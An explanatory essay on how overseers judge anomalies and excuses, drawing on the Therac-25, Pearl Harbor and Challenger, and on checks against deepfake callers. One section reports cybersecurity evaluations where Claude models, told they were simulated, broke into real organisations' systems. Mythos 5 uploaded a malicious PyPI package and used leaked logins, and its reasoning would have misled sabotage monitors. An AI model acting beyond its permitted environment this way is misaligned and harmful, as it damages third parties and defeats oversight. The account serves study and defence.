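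*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened at a Texas cancer centre on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. When she started the treatment, the machine paused and showed "Malfunction 54". According to the display, the machine had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. She pressed "P", and the same thing happened again.

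The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator didn't know, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

The low reading made the pause look like another harmless underdose. But the reading came from the machine whose behaviour was in question, and the radiation had probably overwhelmed its sensors. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that the error code meant the dose was either too high or too low.

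AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical problem instead. An independent engineering firm tested that idea and found that the machine did not appear capable of giving a shock. The centre now had no explanation, but it put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

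The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator would. An AECL engineer also failed to reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist, unless the test matches the original conditions.

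A few months earlier, staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had investigated a striped burn on the hip of a patient treated in December 1985. She slept with a heating pad, so they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They also suspected the slotted trays used in her treatment, but had thrown those away before they realised the burn was abnormal.

AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. But AECL had modified that machine in September because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. The staff recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine, which overdosed another patient about a year later.

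### The bombers that really were coming

A ready explanation can be true and still have nothing to do with the anomaly. At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two army privates at the Opana Point radar station in Hawaii detected aircraft heading for Oahu. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* reports that they called the radar signal the "largest blip they had ever seen". They phoned the information centre, where the only officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a pilot on his second shift there with no training for the job.

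A friend had told Tyler that a local radio station played Hawaiian music without interruption to guide in bombers from the US mainland. Tyler had heard the music on the way to work, so he assumed the planes were American and told the privates not to worry. The planes were Japanese, and the attack on Pearl Harbor began about half an hour later.

American B-17 bombers were due from San Francisco that day, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. Checking only whether bombers were coming would have made Tyler more confident in his mistake. He needed to know whether those bombers could account for this blip. The direction was little help, because the detected aircraft were approaching almost along the line from San Francisco. Their number might have been more useful, since the radar operator had told him there were a lot of them.

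Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler testified to the Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry, that he had only suspected that bombers were coming and had told nobody about the report (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). He had seen the plotting board in use only once before, and that morning it looked normal to him. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes his later explanation that the centre did not yet have staff to identify aircraft.

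Several boards of inquiry cleared Tyler of negligence, and he may not have been able to find out in time whose aircraft they were. But being unable to test the explanation did not make it more likely to be true. He could still have passed on a report of a large group of unidentified aircraft.

### How people get used to warnings

Tyler was new to the job, but experienced people can learn to overlook an anomaly because they have seen it so often. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls one version of this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own standards as normal. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

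Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the seals and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

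Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process, though she had expected to find managers breaking the rules. Following a procedure may therefore not be enough, because reviewers can explain each anomaly to their own satisfaction while tolerating more and more damage. They are less likely to let this happen if they compare each anomaly with the original design standard instead of with the last anomaly that proved harmless.

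Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect on one person within an hour. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which a total of 256 students operated a simulated chemical plant. The students had to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

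In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. When only 10% of alarms were true, they acted on about 16% of them by the second round. When at least 70% were true, they acted on almost all. Ignoring unreliable alarms was sensible in the experiment because the scoring penalised missing a faulty container no more than reworking a good one, but the same habit would be dangerous on a machine that can kill a patient.

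In the second experiment, the students could check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. They then hardly ever ignored an alarm, even when 90% were false, and the students with those alarms made the right decision on 98% of them. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. Adding a third task had more effect, and 3 of the 12 people with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them. So people will check a doubtful warning if they have the means and the time. The Texas operator could press a key to continue, but had no working picture or sound from the treatment room.

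Some people compromise by acting on only some alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), about 90% of 138 students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of them will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for ignoring every alarm. They will also miss three-quarters of the real faults.

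In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing on public warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people usually respond just as well to a later warning if they understand why the last one was false. But Mackie notes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it prompt less action over time.

### When the model accepts the cover story

AI systems can also be too ready to accept an innocent explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The testers didn't know this explanation was false when they supplied it, and the models accepted it.

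Anthropic at first thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic revised that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. Before the upload, the model had remarked that PyPI's bot defences smelled like "the REAL internet". It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that this one was probably simulated.

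The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because anyone told they are in a realistic simulation should expect realistic details. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the systems were real, even when searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unusual in such an exercise.

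Changing the evidence was a more revealing test. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed the systems were simulated, doubts about that should have made it less likely to proceed. The investigators reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, and added signs that the systems were real. In about 88% of runs it then acknowledged that the target might be real, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an outright statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The belief therefore did affect the model's behaviour, but the model kept it until the evidence was nearly certain.

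The investigators also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that it might be in up to about 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal state gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic did not treat as decisive.

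Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The percentages are approximate because AI systems classified many of the answers. The reruns also started partway through, so the model's earlier harmful actions may have encouraged it to continue. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but has agreed to let the evaluation organisation METR investigate independently.

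Another Claude model tested whether the internet was real but still got the answer wrong. It treated 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a fresh copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way. The model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when the investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The excuse could also mislead a checker. Anthropic tested new monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

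### A procedure for anomalies

In the earlier example, a coding system reported success with some test results missing and a note that a tool had timed out. The overseer should record the anomaly before considering the note. The record should include which results are missing, when the tests ran and what the system was supposed to deliver. If the note arrives with the report, a simple program can compare the results with the list of tests before anyone reads the note. The Yakima staff lost a possible explanation when they threw away the trays, so the overseer should also save anything that might soon disappear, such as temporary files.

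Next, the overseer should list the possible causes and write down what each would predict.

| Possible cause | What the overseer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A passing fault in the tool | The server's log shows that those tests timed out, and they pass when someone reruns them |
| A fault in the new code makes the tests hang | The same tests time out on every rerun, but not with the old code |
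| The reporting software lost the results | The server's log shows that the tests finished and passed |
| The system left out tests that failed | The server's log shows that the tests finished and failed |

The list should include several innocent causes, and more than one may apply, as with the three Claude bugs. Writing the predictions down first makes it harder to fit the evidence to a favourite explanation.

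The overseer then has to test the excuse with evidence that the system did not supply. A log kept by the test server would work if the coding system cannot edit it, but the system's own summary of that log would not be enough, since AI systems can give convincing but false accounts of what they did. The evidence must also concern this particular anomaly. Learning that the tool had timed out for somebody else that afternoon would make the excuse more plausible, but it would not show that a timeout caused this anomaly.

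The overseer should also record how often the same excuse comes up and in what circumstances. The Therac-20, a related machine, had the same software bug as the Therac-25, but its protective circuits shut off the beam. The University of Chicago's Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week when new students started using it, then worked normally for months. One blown fuse would have meant little, but the physicist Frank Borger traced the pattern to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, which led him to the bug.

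Suppose the coding system's tool normally times out in 2% of runs, so the overseer would expect about four timeouts in 200 runs. If the system reported 12, the overseer could no longer dismiss them as bad luck, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. An overloaded server could still be to blame, so the count would not show that the reports were false. Teams also need to share their counts, because the hospitals in Yakima and Texas each believed their case was the only one.

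If the overseer can't run the test, perhaps because the server has deleted its log, the record should say "unexplained", not "timeout". An open case should also have practical consequences, such as holding back the code until someone has checked the untested parts. The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown but kept using the machine as before.

Even a confirmed cause explains only the anomaly it produced. Leveson and Turner stress that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe.

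### The cost of checking everything

Checking takes time from other work. In Manzey's experiments, when no more than half the alarms were true, students who could check alarms completed about 19% fewer supply orders than those who couldn't. These were different students in separate experiments, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much checking reduces other work.

An overseer can reduce the work by using a simple check to decide which cases need a closer look. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like the ones it had found. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found no other cases as serious as the four already known. But a simple search can miss incidents. An earlier one, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained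 the fourth incident. Using Claude as the reviewer is also risky, because the reasoning that misled the monitor might mislead Claude too.

Suppose an overseer's systems produce 1,000 anomalies a week and each takes ten minutes to investigate. Investigating them all would take about 167 hours, which is full-time work for four people. If a program could compare each excuse with the server's log and clear 950 of the anomalies, the other 50 would take just over eight hours.

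The overseer should also investigate a random sample of the cleared cases. If all 60 cases in a sample proved harmless, it would be unlikely that as many as 5% of the cleared cases involved a real problem. But a sample that size could easily miss a rare disaster. The Texas cancer centre had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first serious accident.

An overseer should therefore give the possible harm as much weight as the likelihood of a problem. Missing test results for a spelling checker can wait, but if they are missing for software that controls a radiation beam, the software should not run until someone has explained why. Some checks are also quick enough to do every time. Even at a clinic with 40 malfunctions a day, a one-minute check on the patient after each one would take only 40 minutes. Such a check would probably have prevented the second dose in Texas.

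## Which checks still work when the signal is poor?

Looking at the patient would have been a good check in Texas because it did not rely on the machine's reading. An accountant on a bad video call likewise needs a check that does not rely on the picture.

### When the caller doesn't finish the check

In March 2026 Jim Browning, a YouTuber who investigates scams, posted a video of a call with a man who had offered to recover stolen cryptocurrency. Browning suspected that the man's face was AI-generated and asked him to hold three fingers in front of it. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* reports that the man tried and the fingers visibly warped. But Tech Times UK's *Three-Finger Test Exposes Possible AI Deepfake During Video Call With Crypto Scammer* (2026) reports that he held up two fingers, then three near his collar, and never put them in front of his face. He objected, "That's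 too much to ask somebody", and eventually left.

If Tech Times UK is right, the video does not prove that the face was fake, because a real person might also find the request silly. Either way, the man did not complete the check, and a caller who gives an excuse instead of completing a check has not passed it, even if the excuse is true. If the director's camera really is broken, the accountant knows why there is no picture but still has no evidence of who is speaking.

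The accountant doesn't have to treat an unfinished check as fraud. They can hold the payment and try another check, as long as the caller doesn't choose which one. When Browning first asked for proof of identity, the man took a framed certificate off the wall and showed it to the camera, which looked cooperative but proved little because anyone can print a certificate.

A bad connection affects some checks much more than others.

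| Check | What it relies on | Effect of a bad connection | How an impostor might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback | A phone number the company already had | Small, if the two people can understand each other | Take over the director's phone |
| Shared secret | Something only the two people know | Small, because the caller can repeat the answer | Find out or guess the answer |
| Second approver | A colleague with separate evidence | None, if the colleague doesn't rely on the call | Fool both people with the same evidence |
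| Gesture or voice task | Weaknesses in current fakes | Can hide a fake's faults or make a real person look fake | Use better software |
| Digital signature | Software that adds the signature and keeps it | Small, unless the signature gets lost on the way | Send something unsigned and explain why |

### Canham's four policies

Canham recommends four policies against impostors, none of which requires staff to recognise a fake.

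Under a shared secret policy, colleagues agree on a question and its answer in advance. Canham suggests a question that sounds like ordinary business, so that an impostor doesn't realise it is a test. The Ferrari executive improvised this kind of check by asking about a book. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people, told Arshad that relatives should agree on a code word. Canham adds that asking supposed kidnappers for a code word can unsettle them even if the family never arranged one.

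A shared secret works on a bad line because the caller can repeat or spell the answer until the accountant hears it. The answer should not be something an impostor could find on social media. The accountant should never say it first, since an impostor who heard it could use it on somebody else. A wrong answer does not prove fraud, because honest people sometimes forget, but the accountant should still contact the real director and alert the security team.

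A "never do" policy lists requests that leaders will never make. After several gift card scams, one director emailed all staff to say that he would never ask anyone to buy gift cards. Staff who know this don't have to weigh up the caller's story. A company can't ban payments to suppliers in the same way, but it could tell staff that nobody will ever ask them to install software during a call or to skip a callback. Staff would then have known to refuse the request that followed the BlueNoroff hackers' fake audio problem.

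Canham also recommends having two people approve very large payments, but only sparingly, because it is slow and takes up staff time. In the invented example at the start, an accountant who had accepted an excuse missed 37% of fakes. If two such approvers made their mistakes independently, both would miss only about 14%. But two people who watch the same blurred face will often make the same mistake, so the second approver should be someone who was not on the call. At Arup, the other people who appeared to agree with the worker were also fake.

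The last policy is to verify a request through a second channel. Canham once interviewed a victim of email fraud who had been suspicious enough to ask whether the request was genuine, but had sent the question to the address the request came from. A criminal controlled that mailbox and replied that the transfer should go ahead.

The victim checked and got an answer, but both the question and the answer went through the suspect channel. Calling a number in the email's signature or replying on Telegram to BlueNoroff's invitations would have had the same weakness. Some of those invitations came from a real contact's hijacked account. The accountant should use a number that the company had on record before the request arrived.

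The accountant also has to place the call. Fraudsters can fake the number shown on a phone's screen (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026, *CallShield*), so an incoming call from the director's number is very weak evidence that the director is calling. When the accountant dials that number, the call should reach the director's own phone. A crackling line then matters little, because the accountant doesn't have to judge whether the voice sounds right.

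### A secret carried inside the call

Rabhi and colleagues also built a system that checks a shared secret automatically. Two people who trust each other first store the same secret key on their phones. During a call, one phone sends a challenge and the other uses the key to work out a reply that a phone without the key could not produce. The phones hide these messages in the speech as changes too slight for people to notice. The speech carries one bit every 40 milliseconds, or 25 bits a second.

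Phone lines damage some of those bits. Even on clean audio, only 67% of messages arrived without an error, so the system corrects errors and resends messages that fail. With these measures, 99.2% of genuine attempts succeeded on clean audio and more than 95% under common kinds of distortion. No attacker without the key got through. The exchange took 63 seconds on average.

Noise can therefore make a genuine caller fail but doesn't help an impostor pass, which makes this check much safer than judging a blurred face. A failure is still fairly weak evidence that the caller is an impostor. Suppose one caller in a hundred is an impostor and 5% of genuine callers fail because of the line. Out of 10,000 calls, all 100 impostors and 495 genuine callers would fail, so only 17% of the failures would be impostors. After a failure, the accountant should ring back rather than accuse anyone.

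The system has to be on both phones before the call, which rules it out for a new supplier. It also checks the phone rather than the person, so a thief with the director's unlocked phone might pass.

### Asking the caller to do something

The three-finger test is an example of challenge-response, in which the checker asks for something that a live fake does badly. A hand in front of the face is difficult for face-swapping software, which has to replace the face without painting over the fingers.

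For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people doing eight such tasks, including covering part of the face with a hand, pressing a finger into a cheek and sticking out their tongue. They then used three programs to make fakes of these performances. Shown a selection of the real and fake videos, 43 people who had passed a short test on spotting faults told real from fake with 81.2% accuracy. Hands in front of the face exposed the fakes best.

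The tasks raised the judges' suspicion scores by 25% for fakes from the most convincing program, but also by 12% for genuine videos. Flashing a light at the face led judges to mistake some real people for fakes and some fakes for real.

The researchers then improved that program with more varied footage, about three weeks of training and a component that recognises objects in front of the face. The new version coped much better, especially with hands, but a series of four tasks still exposed it. Judges' average suspicion rose to nearly 90%, far above the 37% threshold that had best separated real from fake.

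In October 2026 Firc and colleagues reported a test of newer face swaps in 108 live sessions with six people. Software, rather than people, judged the sessions. While callers held still, the software gave a fake session a higher suspicion score than a genuine one 88% of the time. The figure rose to 99% when the researchers averaged the software's scores over several random gestures.

But covering the face did not help against FaceFusion, a free face-swapping tool, when it ran with a setting designed to preserve hands. The same score was 91% when callers held still and 84% when they covered part of their face. With six people and several comparisons, the drop could be partly chance, but it is still a reason not to rely on holding up three fingers in particular. Turning the head did better against both tools, though the study was too small to show that it reliably beats holding still.

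The results also cover only sessions that callers completed. Firc and colleagues discarded those that timed out and did not record how many there were. The figures would therefore exclude an impostor who gave up halfway and blamed the wifi.

### Whispering and singing down the phone

On a phone call, the accountant could instead ask the caller to make an unusual sound. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) recorded 100 people doing 20 vocal tasks and used the recordings to make 1.6 million fakes. Listeners were right 52% of the time with ordinary speech, little better than guessing. They were right 85% of the time when speakers cupped a hand over their mouth and 90% when speakers talked over a song. Across ordinary speech and the ten most useful tasks, they averaged 72.6%.

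Advice from a detector raised listeners' accuracy to 79.4%. Accuracy reached 84.5% when the detector's answer could override a listener's less confident one, but the detector alone scored 87.7%. Listeners corrected only 45% of their mistakes when the detector was right, and gave up a right answer 30% of the time when it was wrong.

The scoring in *PITCH* treats an unfinished task much as the accountant should:

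suspicion = 1 − min(C, R/5)

C is 1 if the speaker did the task and 0 if not, and R is a rating from 1 to 5 of how natural the speaker sounded. Someone who whispers when asked and gets a rating of 4 has a suspicion score of 0.2. Someone who declines to whisper scores 1, the maximum, even if their voice sounds perfect.

Voice tasks also go out of date. Six of the nine tasks in an earlier system, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), were ineffective against a newer voice cloner. *PITCH* is now two years old, and the researchers had not tested it against commercial voice cloners.

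None of these studies shows how well people would do on a poor connection. The listeners in *PITCH* heard recordings chosen for their high quality, and the gesture studies used good cameras. A bad connection could blur the edge of a hand, and background noise removal in the call software might remove the song.

Timing checks have the same problem. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a caller's eyes respond to random changes in position and brightness. The score falls with the square of any extra delay. A slow connection adds delay just as a live fake does, so the system might reject genuine callers unless it could tell the two causes apart.

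Asking a caller to make a random series of gestures is a reasonable way to catch an impostor with poor software. But passing the test shows only that the accountant saw nothing wrong, which is not enough to justify releasing $1 million.

### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA, a standard for tracking where media comes from, uses signatures in its content credentials. These are records attached to a photo, video or sound file that can show which device or program made it and how it was edited.

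A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that its content is true. A fraudster could sign a deepfake with their own key. The accountant would need to know that the key belonged to the director, and even then someone might have stolen it.

A missing signature is harder to interpret, because taking a screenshot or sending a video through an app that strips metadata can remove the credentials from a genuine file. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note in *What I See is What I Hear* that standards such as C2PA depend on widespread adoption at every stage, from making a file to viewing it.

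Suppose one video message in a hundred is fake, and fakes never carry the company's signature. A missing signature then raises the chance of a fake from 1% to just 1.05% if only 5% of genuine messages arrive signed, but to 17% if 95% do. Until signatures are that common, "the app must have removed it" will usually be true, so it is also a plausible excuse for a fake.

Phone companies in the US already sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. As Rabhi and colleagues explain, its signatures identify the company that put the call on the network, not the person speaking. They often disappear when a call passes through older equipment. A quarter of signed calls at the middle of the system's three confidence levels were robocalls.

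### Following the rules under pressure

A callback works only if the accountant makes it. Canham thinks the greatest difficulty with these policies is that people tend to get round them when they are short of time, find the check inconvenient or feel sorry for someone. Canham's example of sympathy is the employee who dropped a security fob in the toilet. Canham doesn't measure how often such excuses work, and neither *GOTCHA* nor *PITCH* tests whether staff insist on a check when a senior colleague objects.

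Participants in *PITCH* said they would be willing to do the ten best tasks to verify themselves. That is mildly encouraging, but they were research volunteers, and a director in a hurry may be less willing. Browning could keep repeating an awkward request because the caller had no power over Browning's job.

The alarm experiments suggest that people will make a quick check if they aren't too busy. A company that wants its staff to ring back should therefore make the right number easy to find and not penalise anyone for the delay.

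The kidnapping call in California shows why it helps to involve someone else. The caller had ordered Deborah Del Mastro not to speak, but someone who wasn't on the call could have rung her daughter without defying the caller.

The same arrangement would help with the fob. The employee could go to a help desk, which would ring the number in their staff record and then issue a temporary code. The employee would not have to confess to the boss, and the colleague who heard their story would not have to decide whether to waive the check.

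General warnings to distrust voices may do more harm than good. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) describes an online game in which people judged whether recordings were real. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. The ability to tell real from fake (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, and people became slightly more inclined to call a recording fake.

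### People who can't do the test

People already trust honest callers less when their picture freezes, and a gesture test could add to that disadvantage. The system that Firc and colleagues tested rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11%), even with good cameras and daylight. All six participants were from one broad ethnic group, so the study can't show whether people from other groups would fail more often.

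Someone with a tremor, a paralysed face or one usable hand may be unable to make a gesture correctly. Voice tasks exclude other people. *PITCH* reports that its system doesn't yet properly serve people with speech impediments and suggests adjusting the threshold for them. Some tasks are hard for almost everyone. When the researchers asked genuine speakers to hold their noses while talking, evaluators thought only 43% had done it. Someone might also sound "wrong" to an accountant who had rarely heard their accent.

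The person checking may be at a disadvantage too. Pasternak and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 30 clips each. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for hearing participants, mainly because they mistook more genuine clips for fakes (29.7% against 11.2%). When only the voice was fake, hard-of-hearing participants did as well as hearing ones, catching about 90% of the clips, but deaf participants caught just 41%.

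Offering another way to pass a test is better than waiving it for anyone who says they can't do it, which would give impostors an easy excuse, or rejecting everyone who can't do it, which would be unfair. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* that Google is testing a hand-gesture check that switches to visual or audio puzzles for people who can't perform the gestures.

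An alternative check has to be at least as hard to fake as the one it replaces, because impostors will choose the easier one. For a payment, it could be a callback by text relay or a message to the director's account on the company's own system. If everyone uses the alternative for large payments, nobody has to explain a disability or a bad connection to the accountant.

### A glitchy call about $1 million

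The accountant's company should decide most of the procedure before anyone calls. If a callback costs $20 and one caller in a hundred is an impostor, as assumed earlier, ringing back is worthwhile for any payment above $2,000, even when the picture is perfect. The company could require a callback above that amount and for any new bank account. For smaller payments, the accountant could ring back when something looks odd. In the earlier example, a glitch that the caller blamed on the wifi raised the chance of a fake to 25%, so a callback would then be worthwhile above $80.

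Suppose the director now calls from a hotel and asks for a $1 million payment to a new supplier today. When their face smears on screen, they apologise for the wifi.

1. The accountant notes the time, the smear and the apology, but doesn't try to decide whether the wifi caused it.
2. The accountant writes down the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, explains that the company rings back about every large payment, and ends the call. The accountant does not install anything or use a link or number that the caller suggests.
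3. The accountant rings the director on the number in the staff directory and asks which supplier the payment is for and how much it is. On a bad line, it is easier to mishear a "yes" than a name and a figure that the director has to supply.
4. If the director doesn't answer, the accountant tries another route that the caller didn't suggest, such as the director's assistant or the hotel's switchboard. A message claiming that the director's phone has died would explain the silence, but it would not complete the check.
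5. A second approver who was not on the call finds the supplier's number independently and confirms the account details. The real director may have believed a false invoice, and ringing the director would not reveal that.
6. The company pays if the director and the supplier both confirm and all the details match. If either denies the request, the company refuses to pay and the accountant gives the notes to the security team. If the company can't reach one of them, the accountant records the request as "unverified" and the payment waits.

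Waiting can also cost money. Suppose the caller warns that paying tomorrow would mean a $5,000 late fee. With a 25% chance of a fake, paying now carries an expected loss of $250,000, so the company should wait. At the company where only one caller in ten thousand is an impostor, the same glitch and apology leave a 0.33% chance of a fake and an expected loss of about $3,300, which is less than the fee. A manager there might reasonably want to make an exception, but the second approver should first ask the supplier whether the fee exists, because an impostor could invent that too.
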